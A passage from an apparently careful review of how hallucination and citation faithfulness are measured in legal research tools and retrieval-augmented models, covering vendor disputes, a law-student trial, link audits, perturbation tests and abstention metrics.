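Many of the errors would pass a check that only confirms the cited case exists. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case decided by a different judge. It also described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision that struck the law down. Westlaw's tool attributed a policy to a court that was only describing it. The policy belonged to the defendant, the company behind the online game *Second Life*.

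Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it listed as retrieved, and judged what had contributed to each hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and faulty reasoning to 28%. For Westlaw's tool the figures were 20% and 61%, which suggests that it often found suitable documents but misread them. Better search would therefore probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool. These causes are informed guesses, because the researchers could not see which passages the model received.

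The researchers also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations also removes the citation that would help a reader find the error.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong tool for researching cases and statutes, as the legal technology blog LawSites reported in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. After Thomson Reuters granted access, the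 researchers added the tool and rechecked every hallucination they had recorded. The results for the original tools barely changed. The Westlaw tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

After the update, Thomson Reuters objected that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely or never ask. The company put the Westlaw tool's accuracy at about 90% in its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. Magesh and colleagues say they chose hard questions to test the marketing claim that retrieval had solved the problem, not to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Their results are a good answer to the claim of "hallucination-free" citations, but the 33% figure doesn't estimate the chance of an error in a routine search. The 90% figure can't establish that chance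 either, because Thomson Reuters has not made the underlying data public.

LexisNexis said that its own analysis had found far fewer hallucinations and that the study defined the term broadly. The company's promise covered only linked citations, which lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be free of hallucinations.

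LexisNexis also pointed out that it had released a new version in late April 2024, after the tests. All the results describe products from the spring of 2024, and both companies have since launched successors. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) names them as Protégé (January 2025) and CoCounsel (August 2025). It also describes a federal appeals court ruling of April 2026 about a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. We can't tell from one brief how often this happens, though the errors resemble those of 2024.

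Vals AI published a newer benchmark, the *Vals Legal AI Report*, in early 2025. vLex, which then owned the research tool Vincent AI, reported in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent matched or beat lawyers' accuracy on four of the five tasks it was tested on. That result can't be used to update the rates for Lexis and Westlaw, because it covers a different product and uses a different measure.

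### A randomized trial with law students

Lawyers are supposed to check a tool's output before using it, so Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested people working with AI. Law students completed six realistic assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. For each one, they used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. A computer randomly divided the students into three groups, which determined the tool they had for each assignment (*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, AEA RCT Registry, 2024).

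| Group | Assignments 1 and 4 | Assignments 2 and 5 | Assignments 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
| B | o1-preview | No AI | Vincent AI |
| C | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |

Every student and every assignment went through all three conditions, so neither an easy assignment nor an unusually able group could give one tool a consistent advantage.

Sources differ on the number of students. The registry entry lists a planned sample of 153. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) gives 127 for the 2025 preprint. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, a guide from Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published article. The article's abstract doesn't include a number.

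The hallucination counts come from the preprint, as vLex quotes them. If all 127 students finished all six assignments, each condition had 254 completed assignments. The intervals below assume that hallucinations occurred independently.

| Condition | Hallucinations | Per 100 assignments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 | 0.2–3.5 |
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4–4.0 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 | 2.2–7.7 |

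vLex announced that Vincent hallucinated "even less than" the law students, but a difference of one is no evidence of that. On the same assumption, the counts are compatible with Vincent users producing anything from about a ninth as many hallucinations as students without AI to more than four times as many. The contrast with o1-preview is more suggestive, though an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.06, just short of the usual threshold. If several hallucinations came from the same student, the uncertainty would be greater still. The published abstract is more careful than the press release, concluding only that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

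The hallucination counts are weaker evidence still because the researchers registered the trial in December 2024, after it had ended, and listed accuracy but not the number of hallucinations among its outcomes. The counts also can't be compared with the rates for legal tools, because neither the abstract nor vLex's release defines a hallucination.

The trial also can't show whether retrieval caused the difference between the two AI tools. Vincent ran on GPT-4o and supplied ready-made prompts, whereas students wrote their own prompts for o1-preview. An arm with GPT-4o alone would have come closer to showing what Vincent's additions contributed. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund the study.

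Fewer hallucinations did not mean better work overall. According to LawSites' report on the preprint, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), both tools raised the graders' scores on four of the six assignments, by roughly 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear gain came with o1-preview on an assignment that focused on a single supplied document.

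### What a human check hides

A student can delete an invented case before handing in the work, and can also introduce errors without any help from AI. Suppose a tool puts *d* errors into the average draft, the student catches a share *c* of them, and the student adds *s* new ones. The submitted work then contains

*d*(1 − *c*) + *s*

errors on average. With *s* = 0, a tool that makes 10 errors of which the student catches 90% gives the same result as a tool that makes 2 of which the student catches half. The submitted work can't distinguish the two, although a hurried user would be much worse off with the first tool. An experimenter who also saved the tools' raw answers could estimate *d* and *c* separately.

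Retrieval may prevent errors, and links to sources may make the remaining ones easier to catch. But a real citation can also make a false statement look trustworthy, so readers check less. The no-AI arm matters because it shows that people also make errors without AI.

In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026), Schwarcz argues that the right question is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That comparison suits a firm deciding whether to adopt a tool, but as a measure of grounding it has a drawback, because the result also depends on who checks the output. The checkers in the trial were students completing assignments rather than lawyers with clients and deadlines. Magesh and colleagues add that checking every statement by hand uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

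### Invented web addresses

A program can mostly determine, without a legal expert, whether a cited web page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) audited the links that commercial products gave as references. A program requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. The audit counted a failed address as stale if there was a saved copy, which meant that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if there was none.

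On 100 research questions, the share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, an agent that searches repeatedly and writes a long report. Including stale links, the failure rate ranged from 5.4% to 18.5%. In another test, with questions from 32 fields, the failure rate also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in health care.

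The two deep research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, so the audit doesn't show that deep research in general leads to more invented links.

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, which is too confident. The archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed, so some links counted as hallucinated were probably real. Hallucinated links can also be missed, because an invented address can lead to a working page if a website redirects unknown addresses.

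The researchers then had three models answer 435 questions with a link checker, and let them replace bad links before finishing each answer. The paper reports that failures fell below 1% for all three, but its breakdown of the final links shows a worse result for GPT-5.1.

| Model | Failed before | Failed after, as reported | Stale or probably hallucinated after | Unclassified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
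| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The 0.6% reported for GPT-5.1 matches the stale links alone and leaves out the 1.8% that were probably hallucinated. If both are counted, failures fell by a factor of about 7, not the reported 26. The checker could not classify many links, often because sites blocked automated requests. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, about another 2% of links from GPT-5.1 and Claude would be dead.

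How well the step works depends on the model as well as the checker. In a preliminary run, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the checker had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links did not work. Even if every link worked, that would show only that the pages exist, not that they support the claims.

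## Does a supporting citation show that the model used the source?

A model that already knows an answer can write it from memory and then cite whichever retrieved passage agrees with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalization. In its example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the pipeline retrieves one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first. It may have read the answer there, or it may have known the answer and looked for a document to match, and the output is the same in both cases.

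They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The model received the document.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally influenced the statement.

A support check tests only whether the document supports the statement. The score is the same whether the model read "Berlin" in the document or remembered it from training, because the claim and the passage are the same in both cases. A better judge would not help, because the text doesn't show where the model got the answer. Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful by design if a separate step adds them after the model has answered.

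Whether the model used the source matters more to a developer who wants to know what a constraint achieved than to a reader checking that Berlin is the capital, who can confirm it from the document either way. Suppose a constrained pipeline answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, each with a supporting citation, and the same model answers 60 of those 80 correctly closed-book. Judging by the citations, the evidence produced all 80 correct answers, but the model may have needed it for only 20. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) calls this problem knowledge leakage.

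Post-rationalization can also hide a future failure. If a hospital changes a recommended dose, a model that has been answering from memory may keep giving the old one, even though its citations looked correct until then.

### Moving a citation with copied words

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to give grounded answers. They reasoned that irrelevant extra text should not change a faithful citation, as long as the answer stays the same. Their test has four steps:

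1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and marks the words that each citation supports.
2. The researchers copy one of these marked statements, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", into another document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for the same statement.

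The original statement reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. In these cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, a stronger claim than the test supports. The researchers added copied words to a document to attract citations, and the 57% is the share of citations that went to it. They didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same document without those words.

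### The missing control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with that control. Its baseline model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to answer from five passages and end every sentence with exactly one citation. A program copied the longest four-word sequence, by character count, from each sentence and added it to the end of another passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still among its passages.

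To isolate the effect of the copied words, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words added) − P(model cites the passage | words not added).

In the main version of the test, the words go into a passage that the model had not cited. Removing them restores the original prompt, and the model gives its original answer again because it always chose its most likely next token. The control rate is therefore zero by construction. When the program swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, the control rate had to be measured and was 0.2% (17 of 7,625 cases).

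The control made a large difference when the words went into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The table shows how often the baseline model cited that passage anywhere in its new answer.

| Dataset | With the words | Without the words | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 points |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 points |
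| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 points |

Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the model already cited them, so the rate without the words was bound to be 100%. Without the control, rates of 79% to 90% could be mistaken for evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the copied claim, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

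This error does not necessarily affect the 55% for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues tied each citation to the copied statement. Their rates may be so much higher partly because of the citation format. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered document and keep the original, whereas in Khan and Bhuyan's format the new citation has to replace the old one. Wallat and colleagues also left out the cases in which the copied words did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan kept them.

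### Training a model to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly teaches it to cite faithfully. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that developers had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The developers used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. All four models received the same prompt and passages, for about 500 questions per dataset. The table gives the attributable rates for the main version of the test.

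| Dataset | Baseline (95% interval) | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The effect of the training is each agent's rate minus the baseline's. Across all agents and datasets, the only significant difference was for R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate was 3.0 points higher (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). This result is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on the citations, so an agent that gave the right answer was not penalized for citing the wrong passage.

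The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, which would halve the 14.0% baseline rate on Natural Questions. The interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. The training evidently didn't come close to eliminating the problem, but it could have reduced the rate by a third without the study detecting it.

The agents had also learned to run their own searches, but here they had to answer from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline, so the models' rates come from somewhat different sets of questions. Search-R1's training data also included part of Natural Questions, but none of the other three datasets.

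### Does a moved citation prove that the original was unfaithful?

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the datasets based on Wikipedia. That rate fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but QAMPARI's is closer to one in eleven. The test also measures how often four copied words can move a citation, which is not quite the same as how often citations are unfaithful.

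The copied words put part of the claim into the altered passage. The prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, so a model that cites the passage with the matching words may just be following instructions. In the Ledger example, the altered passage mentioned the Joker and ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a hurried person might have cited it too. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this alternative explanation, but they didn't check a sample of cases by hand to see how often it applies.

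The original citation and the moved one also come from separate runs. The model could have taken the answer from the Ledger article in the original run, and the added words could have distracted it in the second. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the extra text doesn't change where the model gets its answer.

An unchanged citation doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model that can name the actor who played the Joker without using a source might keep citing the Ledger article because the title matches its answer.

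Evidence from inside a model makes it easier to see why a few words can have this effect. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied Llama 3.1 8B using activation patching. They ran the model twice on the same question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with a document that contained the answer and with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other. After each change, they measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation, with the character "[", rather than end the sentence with a period. If *D* is the strength of that preference, the effect of a change is

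(*D*<sub>patched</sub> − *D*<sub>irrelevant</sub>) / (*D*<sub>relevant</sub> − *D*<sub>irrelevant</sub>).

A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for citing.

The citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The values at the word "Uganda" in the question were enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Many parts of the network contributed, and disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the preference for citing. The values at the answer itself ("Kampala") were not among the strongest influences, although Van Dort and Heuss had expected them to matter a great deal if the model cites a document because it found the answer there.

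They also strengthened the relevant parts by 20%, which made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct.

This suggests that the model decides whether to cite partly by matching names, in a process separate from answering. However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer. The model could have taken "Kampala" from the document and then used a crude rule to decide whether to cite it, and the citation would still name the right source. They also studied only one fairly small model, and most of their analysis used a single document at a time.

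### Replacing a fact in the evidence

Other tests examine whether the answer depends on the evidence, instead of whether the citation moves.

| Test | Informative result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a fact in the passages | The model repeats the original fact, so it didn't follow the altered passages | It might have used the passages if they had been accurate |
| Remove a source | The answer changes, so the source had some influence | If nothing changes, another source may contain the same fact |
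| Ask about facts newer than the model's training | The answer is correct, so the information probably came from the evidence | The result doesn't identify which source the model used |

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used the replacement test on six models. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model answered 1967, so it had followed the passages. When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model still gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two of the altered passages.

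The table shows how often each model gave the original number, leaving out answers that gave neither number. It also shows how often the models cited a source for answers from memory and for answers from the passages.

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
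| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. A citation is therefore very weak evidence of where the answer came from.

The rates depend on how far the false number is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off, 8.2% at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a very implausible date is reasonable, and the model might have relied on the same passage if it had been accurate. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the result as a measure of resistance to contradictory evidence, and treat small changes as the closest approximation to a test of whether the model used the source.

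The test can also err in the other direction. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the correct number for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. With accurate passages, it might have answered some of those 191 from memory, since the passages and its memory would have agreed.

Small oversights can also distort the results. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

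Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could distinguish answers from memory from answers that followed the passages, and the entailment models did no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a source that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for ordinary passages, but it can't explain this result. In the test on Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the number stated in the answer. A competent support check should therefore have rejected them all. The result mainly shows that these entailment models fail to detect changed numbers.

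The replacement test is most useful for comparing two pipelines when both receive the same altered passages. If the constrained version follows the altered passages more often, the constraint has made the model rely more on its evidence. *RAG-Stress* found this pattern when it compared strict and soft instructions. This greater reliance is a weakness if the evidence may contain errors.

### Removing a source

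The removal test deletes one document, generates the answer again and measures the change. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, score the influence of a document as

0.8 × (change in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (change in the citations).

Each change is 0 if nothing differs and 1 if nothing is shared. A cited document with a high score counts as used, and one with a low score counts as a "hallucinated citation". The method also flags documents with a high score but no citation.

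In the paper's worked example, the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One of the cited documents had little influence, while seven uncited documents changed the output. The scoring rule makes such results likely. It normally sets the threshold at the median, so about half of the ten documents will count as influential whatever the model does. The model was limited to two citations, so at least three of the influential documents will usually be uncited. Rewording the answer also counts as a change, even if the meaning stays the same.

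A low score is hard to interpret as well. If two documents both give Berlin as the capital of Germany, removing either one may change nothing, even if the model used both. Faizan and Alharthi accept that their method can't prove that a document had no influence. When Abbas and colleagues scored several removal methods against the results of their replacement test, the methods were only slightly better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. Removing a document takes away some of the support for an answer, but it doesn't create a conflict between the evidence and the model's memory.

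Removing every supporting document avoids the problem of duplicates. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with six models that search a document collection over many steps. Without search, the models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search but the supporting documents were missing, the average fell to 6.2%.

The paper's explanation is that the models mostly guess from memory, search for confirmation, and go wrong when they find none. More than half of their search queries did start from their own ideas rather than from something they had retrieved. But a model that relied only on memory should have kept its closed-book score, so the search results must have affected the answers. Some of the models may have declined to answer when they found no support, as the model in Fasolino's experiment did when it received irrelevant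 passages.

### Asking about new facts

If a fact became public after a model's training ended, the model can't have memorized it. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore also includes 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark where some of them already knew many of the answers. Both sets of questions took people about the same effort, which suggests that the new ones were not simply harder.

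This test is the easiest to interpret for measuring how much the evidence contributes, because the closed-book score to subtract is close to zero. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the page it cited, since several retrieved pages may contain the same fact. The results also may not carry over to older or better-known subjects, where the model can also draw on what it learned in training.

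The questions also go out of date. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) warns that models can answer more of any fixed set from memory as developers train on more recent data. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) makes the questions easier to replace by automatically generating new ones from facts that appear in a newer copy of the database Wikidata but not in an older one.

### Tracing claims in real web searches

Outsiders usually can't alter the pages that a commercial chatbot retrieves, but they can check which pages support its claims. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people had with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the prompts to recent models from the four companies that make these chatbots.

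They took chatbot answers based on web searches, split them into claims, and had language models look for support for each claim. The models first checked the page cited directly after the claim, then the other cited pages, and finally the pages that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited.

- The citation directly after the claim supported 30–46% of claims.
- Other pages cited in the same answer supported a substantial share of the rest.
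- For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited.
- Upwards of 15–20% of claims had no support in any of these pages.

The wide ranges reflect differences between the chatbots and between real conversations and the controlled prompts. Some of the differences may come from the judges, because a different judge assessed each company's answers. On a sample of 30 examples, the judges matched the majority human verdict 93% of the time, but the three human annotators agreed with each other only 78% of the time. Their kappa was 0.17, which indicates agreement little better than chance.

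These figures show where support exists but don't establish which sources the models used. If only an uncited page supports a claim, the model may have used that page without citing it, or it may have learned the fact in training. Amani and colleagues suggest that the unsupported claims came from the models' memory, but some could be faulty inferences from the retrieved pages.

The unsupported claims also seemed less accurate. A different model with web search rated the factuality of ChatGPT's unsupported claims at 2.84 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them and 3.33 for claims supported only by uncited pages. This comparison may be partly circular, since a model that searches the web is more likely to give a low rating to a claim that few pages confirm.

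## How do refusals and lost content affect the comparison?

A pipeline can lower its hallucination rate by declining hard questions, or by answering them and leaving out whatever is difficult to support. Both look like improvements when a score counts only failures. Fasolino's measure, for example, improved partly because it counted every abstention as supported.

Suppose a baseline and a constrained pipeline receive the same 100 questions.

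| | Baseline | Constrained pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 51 |
| Wrong | 20 | 9 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 9% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 20% | 15% |

A constraint can reduce errors by selecting which questions get answered, without making the answers more accurate. Suppose the baseline got 9 wrong among the 60 questions that the constrained pipeline answered, the same number as the constrained pipeline. On the other 40, the baseline was right 29 times and wrong 11 times, so the constrained pipeline avoided 11 errors but lost 29 correct answers. The constraint would still seem to have cut errors by more than half, or the error rate by a quarter if we count only the questions each pipeline answered.

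The selection of questions to decline was still better than chance, since declining 40 at random would have left 12 errors on average, not 9. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, the baseline scores 80 − 20λ and the constrained pipeline 51 − 9λ. The constrained pipeline scores higher only if λ is greater than 29/11, or about 2.6. A penalty that large seems plausible for drug doses but unlikely for film trivia. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, errors are worse than abstentions, but that is true for any λ above zero, so it doesn't show which pipeline is better.

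### Comparing at equal coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a pipeline answers. Selective error, also called risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. For the constrained pipeline, this is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09.

If a pipeline gives each answer a confidence score, an evaluator can discard the answers below a threshold and recalculate both figures. Raising the threshold step by step and plotting selective error against coverage produces a risk–coverage curve. The baseline in the example might have these points on its curve:

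| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20 | 20% |
| The 80 most confident | 80% | 12 | 15% |
| The 60 most confident | 60% | 6 | 10% |
| The 40 most confident | 40% | 2 | 5% |

At 60% coverage, the baseline's selective error is 10%, compared with 15% for the constrained pipeline. At a selective error of 15%, the baseline answers 80 questions, while the constrained pipeline answers 60. The developer would do better to drop the constraint and withhold the least confident answers.

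Here each version answers its own choice of 60 questions, so the comparison also measures how well each version selects questions. Scoring both versions on the same 60 questions measures only answer quality. A pipeline without confidence scores gives a single point instead of a curve, but an evaluator can still lower the baseline's coverage to match it.

### A hallucination rate that leaves out correct answers

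*AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), tests factual knowledge without documents or tools, so it measures closed-book answers, not grounding. The firm Artificial Analysis runs the test, which now has 3,000 questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for errors encourages models to attempt every question.

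Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong. The same errors give very different rates:

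| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12/100 | 12% |
| Questions answered correctly or wrongly | 12/91 | 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 12/21 | 57% |

The published scores are rounded, so the last figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Even so, reading it as the share of the model's answers that were false would overstate that share by a factor of about four.

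A model can raise this rate just by learning more. If it answers 60 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, the rate is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the rate doubles to 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, although it makes no more errors than before. A model that knows little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest, at 8%. A model that answered 10 questions correctly, got 7 wrong and declined 83 would also have a rate of about 8%, yet 41% of its answers would be wrong.

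The rate is informative when read alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by four points. Because the new model missed fewer questions and had a lower rate on those it missed, it gave at least 40% fewer wrong answers. The firm notes that some other models have improved their rates while losing accuracy. An evaluator who publishes the numbers of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

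### An instruction to abstain, with and without a gate

An instruction to abstain is very easy to add, so any more elaborate mechanism should be compared against it. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested both approaches on three older OpenAI models. Its 50 questions were divided equally among five kinds: answerable from the supplied text, unanswerable, answered differently by two sources, paired with related text that lacked the answer, and unanswerable but with a demand for a confident reply.

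The added mechanism is a gate that blocks weakly supported answers. It uses three scores from 0 to 1: the agreement *A* among three answers to the same question, the stability *P* of the answer when the question is reworded, and the share *C* of the answer's content words that match the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy, which includes correct abstentions, and the second is the hallucination rate.

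| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62%, 38% | 98%, 0% | 80%, 20% | 98%, 0% |
| GPT-4o | 70%, 30% | 98%, 0% | 82%, 18% | 98%, 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50%, 50% | 94%, 6% | 76%, 24% | 96%, 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms, but the table contradicts this for two of the three models. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the instruction alone eliminated hallucinations, and adding the gate did not change the totals. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gate reduced hallucinations from three to two. The combined version needs about 22 model calls per question.

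The gate alone did worst when sources conflicted, letting through 7 of 10 answers from each of the two newer models. A model that consistently picks one side scores high for agreement and stability, and the words in its answers appear in the text.

The mix of questions also favors abstention, which was the correct response to 40 of the 50. A pipeline that declined every question would therefore score 80% for accuracy with no hallucinations, matching the gate's accuracy on GPT-4o mini and beating it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, but ten questions are too few to estimate how many correct answers a user would lose.

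A second test gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted any answer as a hallucination. With the instruction, the two newer models abstained every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained only 62 times. The gate raised that to 100, which is the best evidence in its favor. However, *C* is zero when there is no text, so an answer can pass only if *A* and *P* add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. A rule that declined whenever the text was missing would have matched the gate's result with far fewer calls.

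### Missing and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asked the same questions with four kinds of evidence, always in five passages:

- Supportive: all five passages come from sources that contain the answer.
- Degraded: three do, and two are related passages without the answer.
- Missing: none of the five contains the answer.
- Misleading: one passage has been edited to give a wrong answer, and four lack any answer.

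Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered 1,000 questions, and 532 of these allowed a clean edit for the misleading version. Setiawan compared five policies that all began with an instruction to answer only from the passages.

| Policy | Answered with misleading evidence | Answered with supportive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the evidence is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
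| The same, with step-by-step reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if a confident closed-book answer differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

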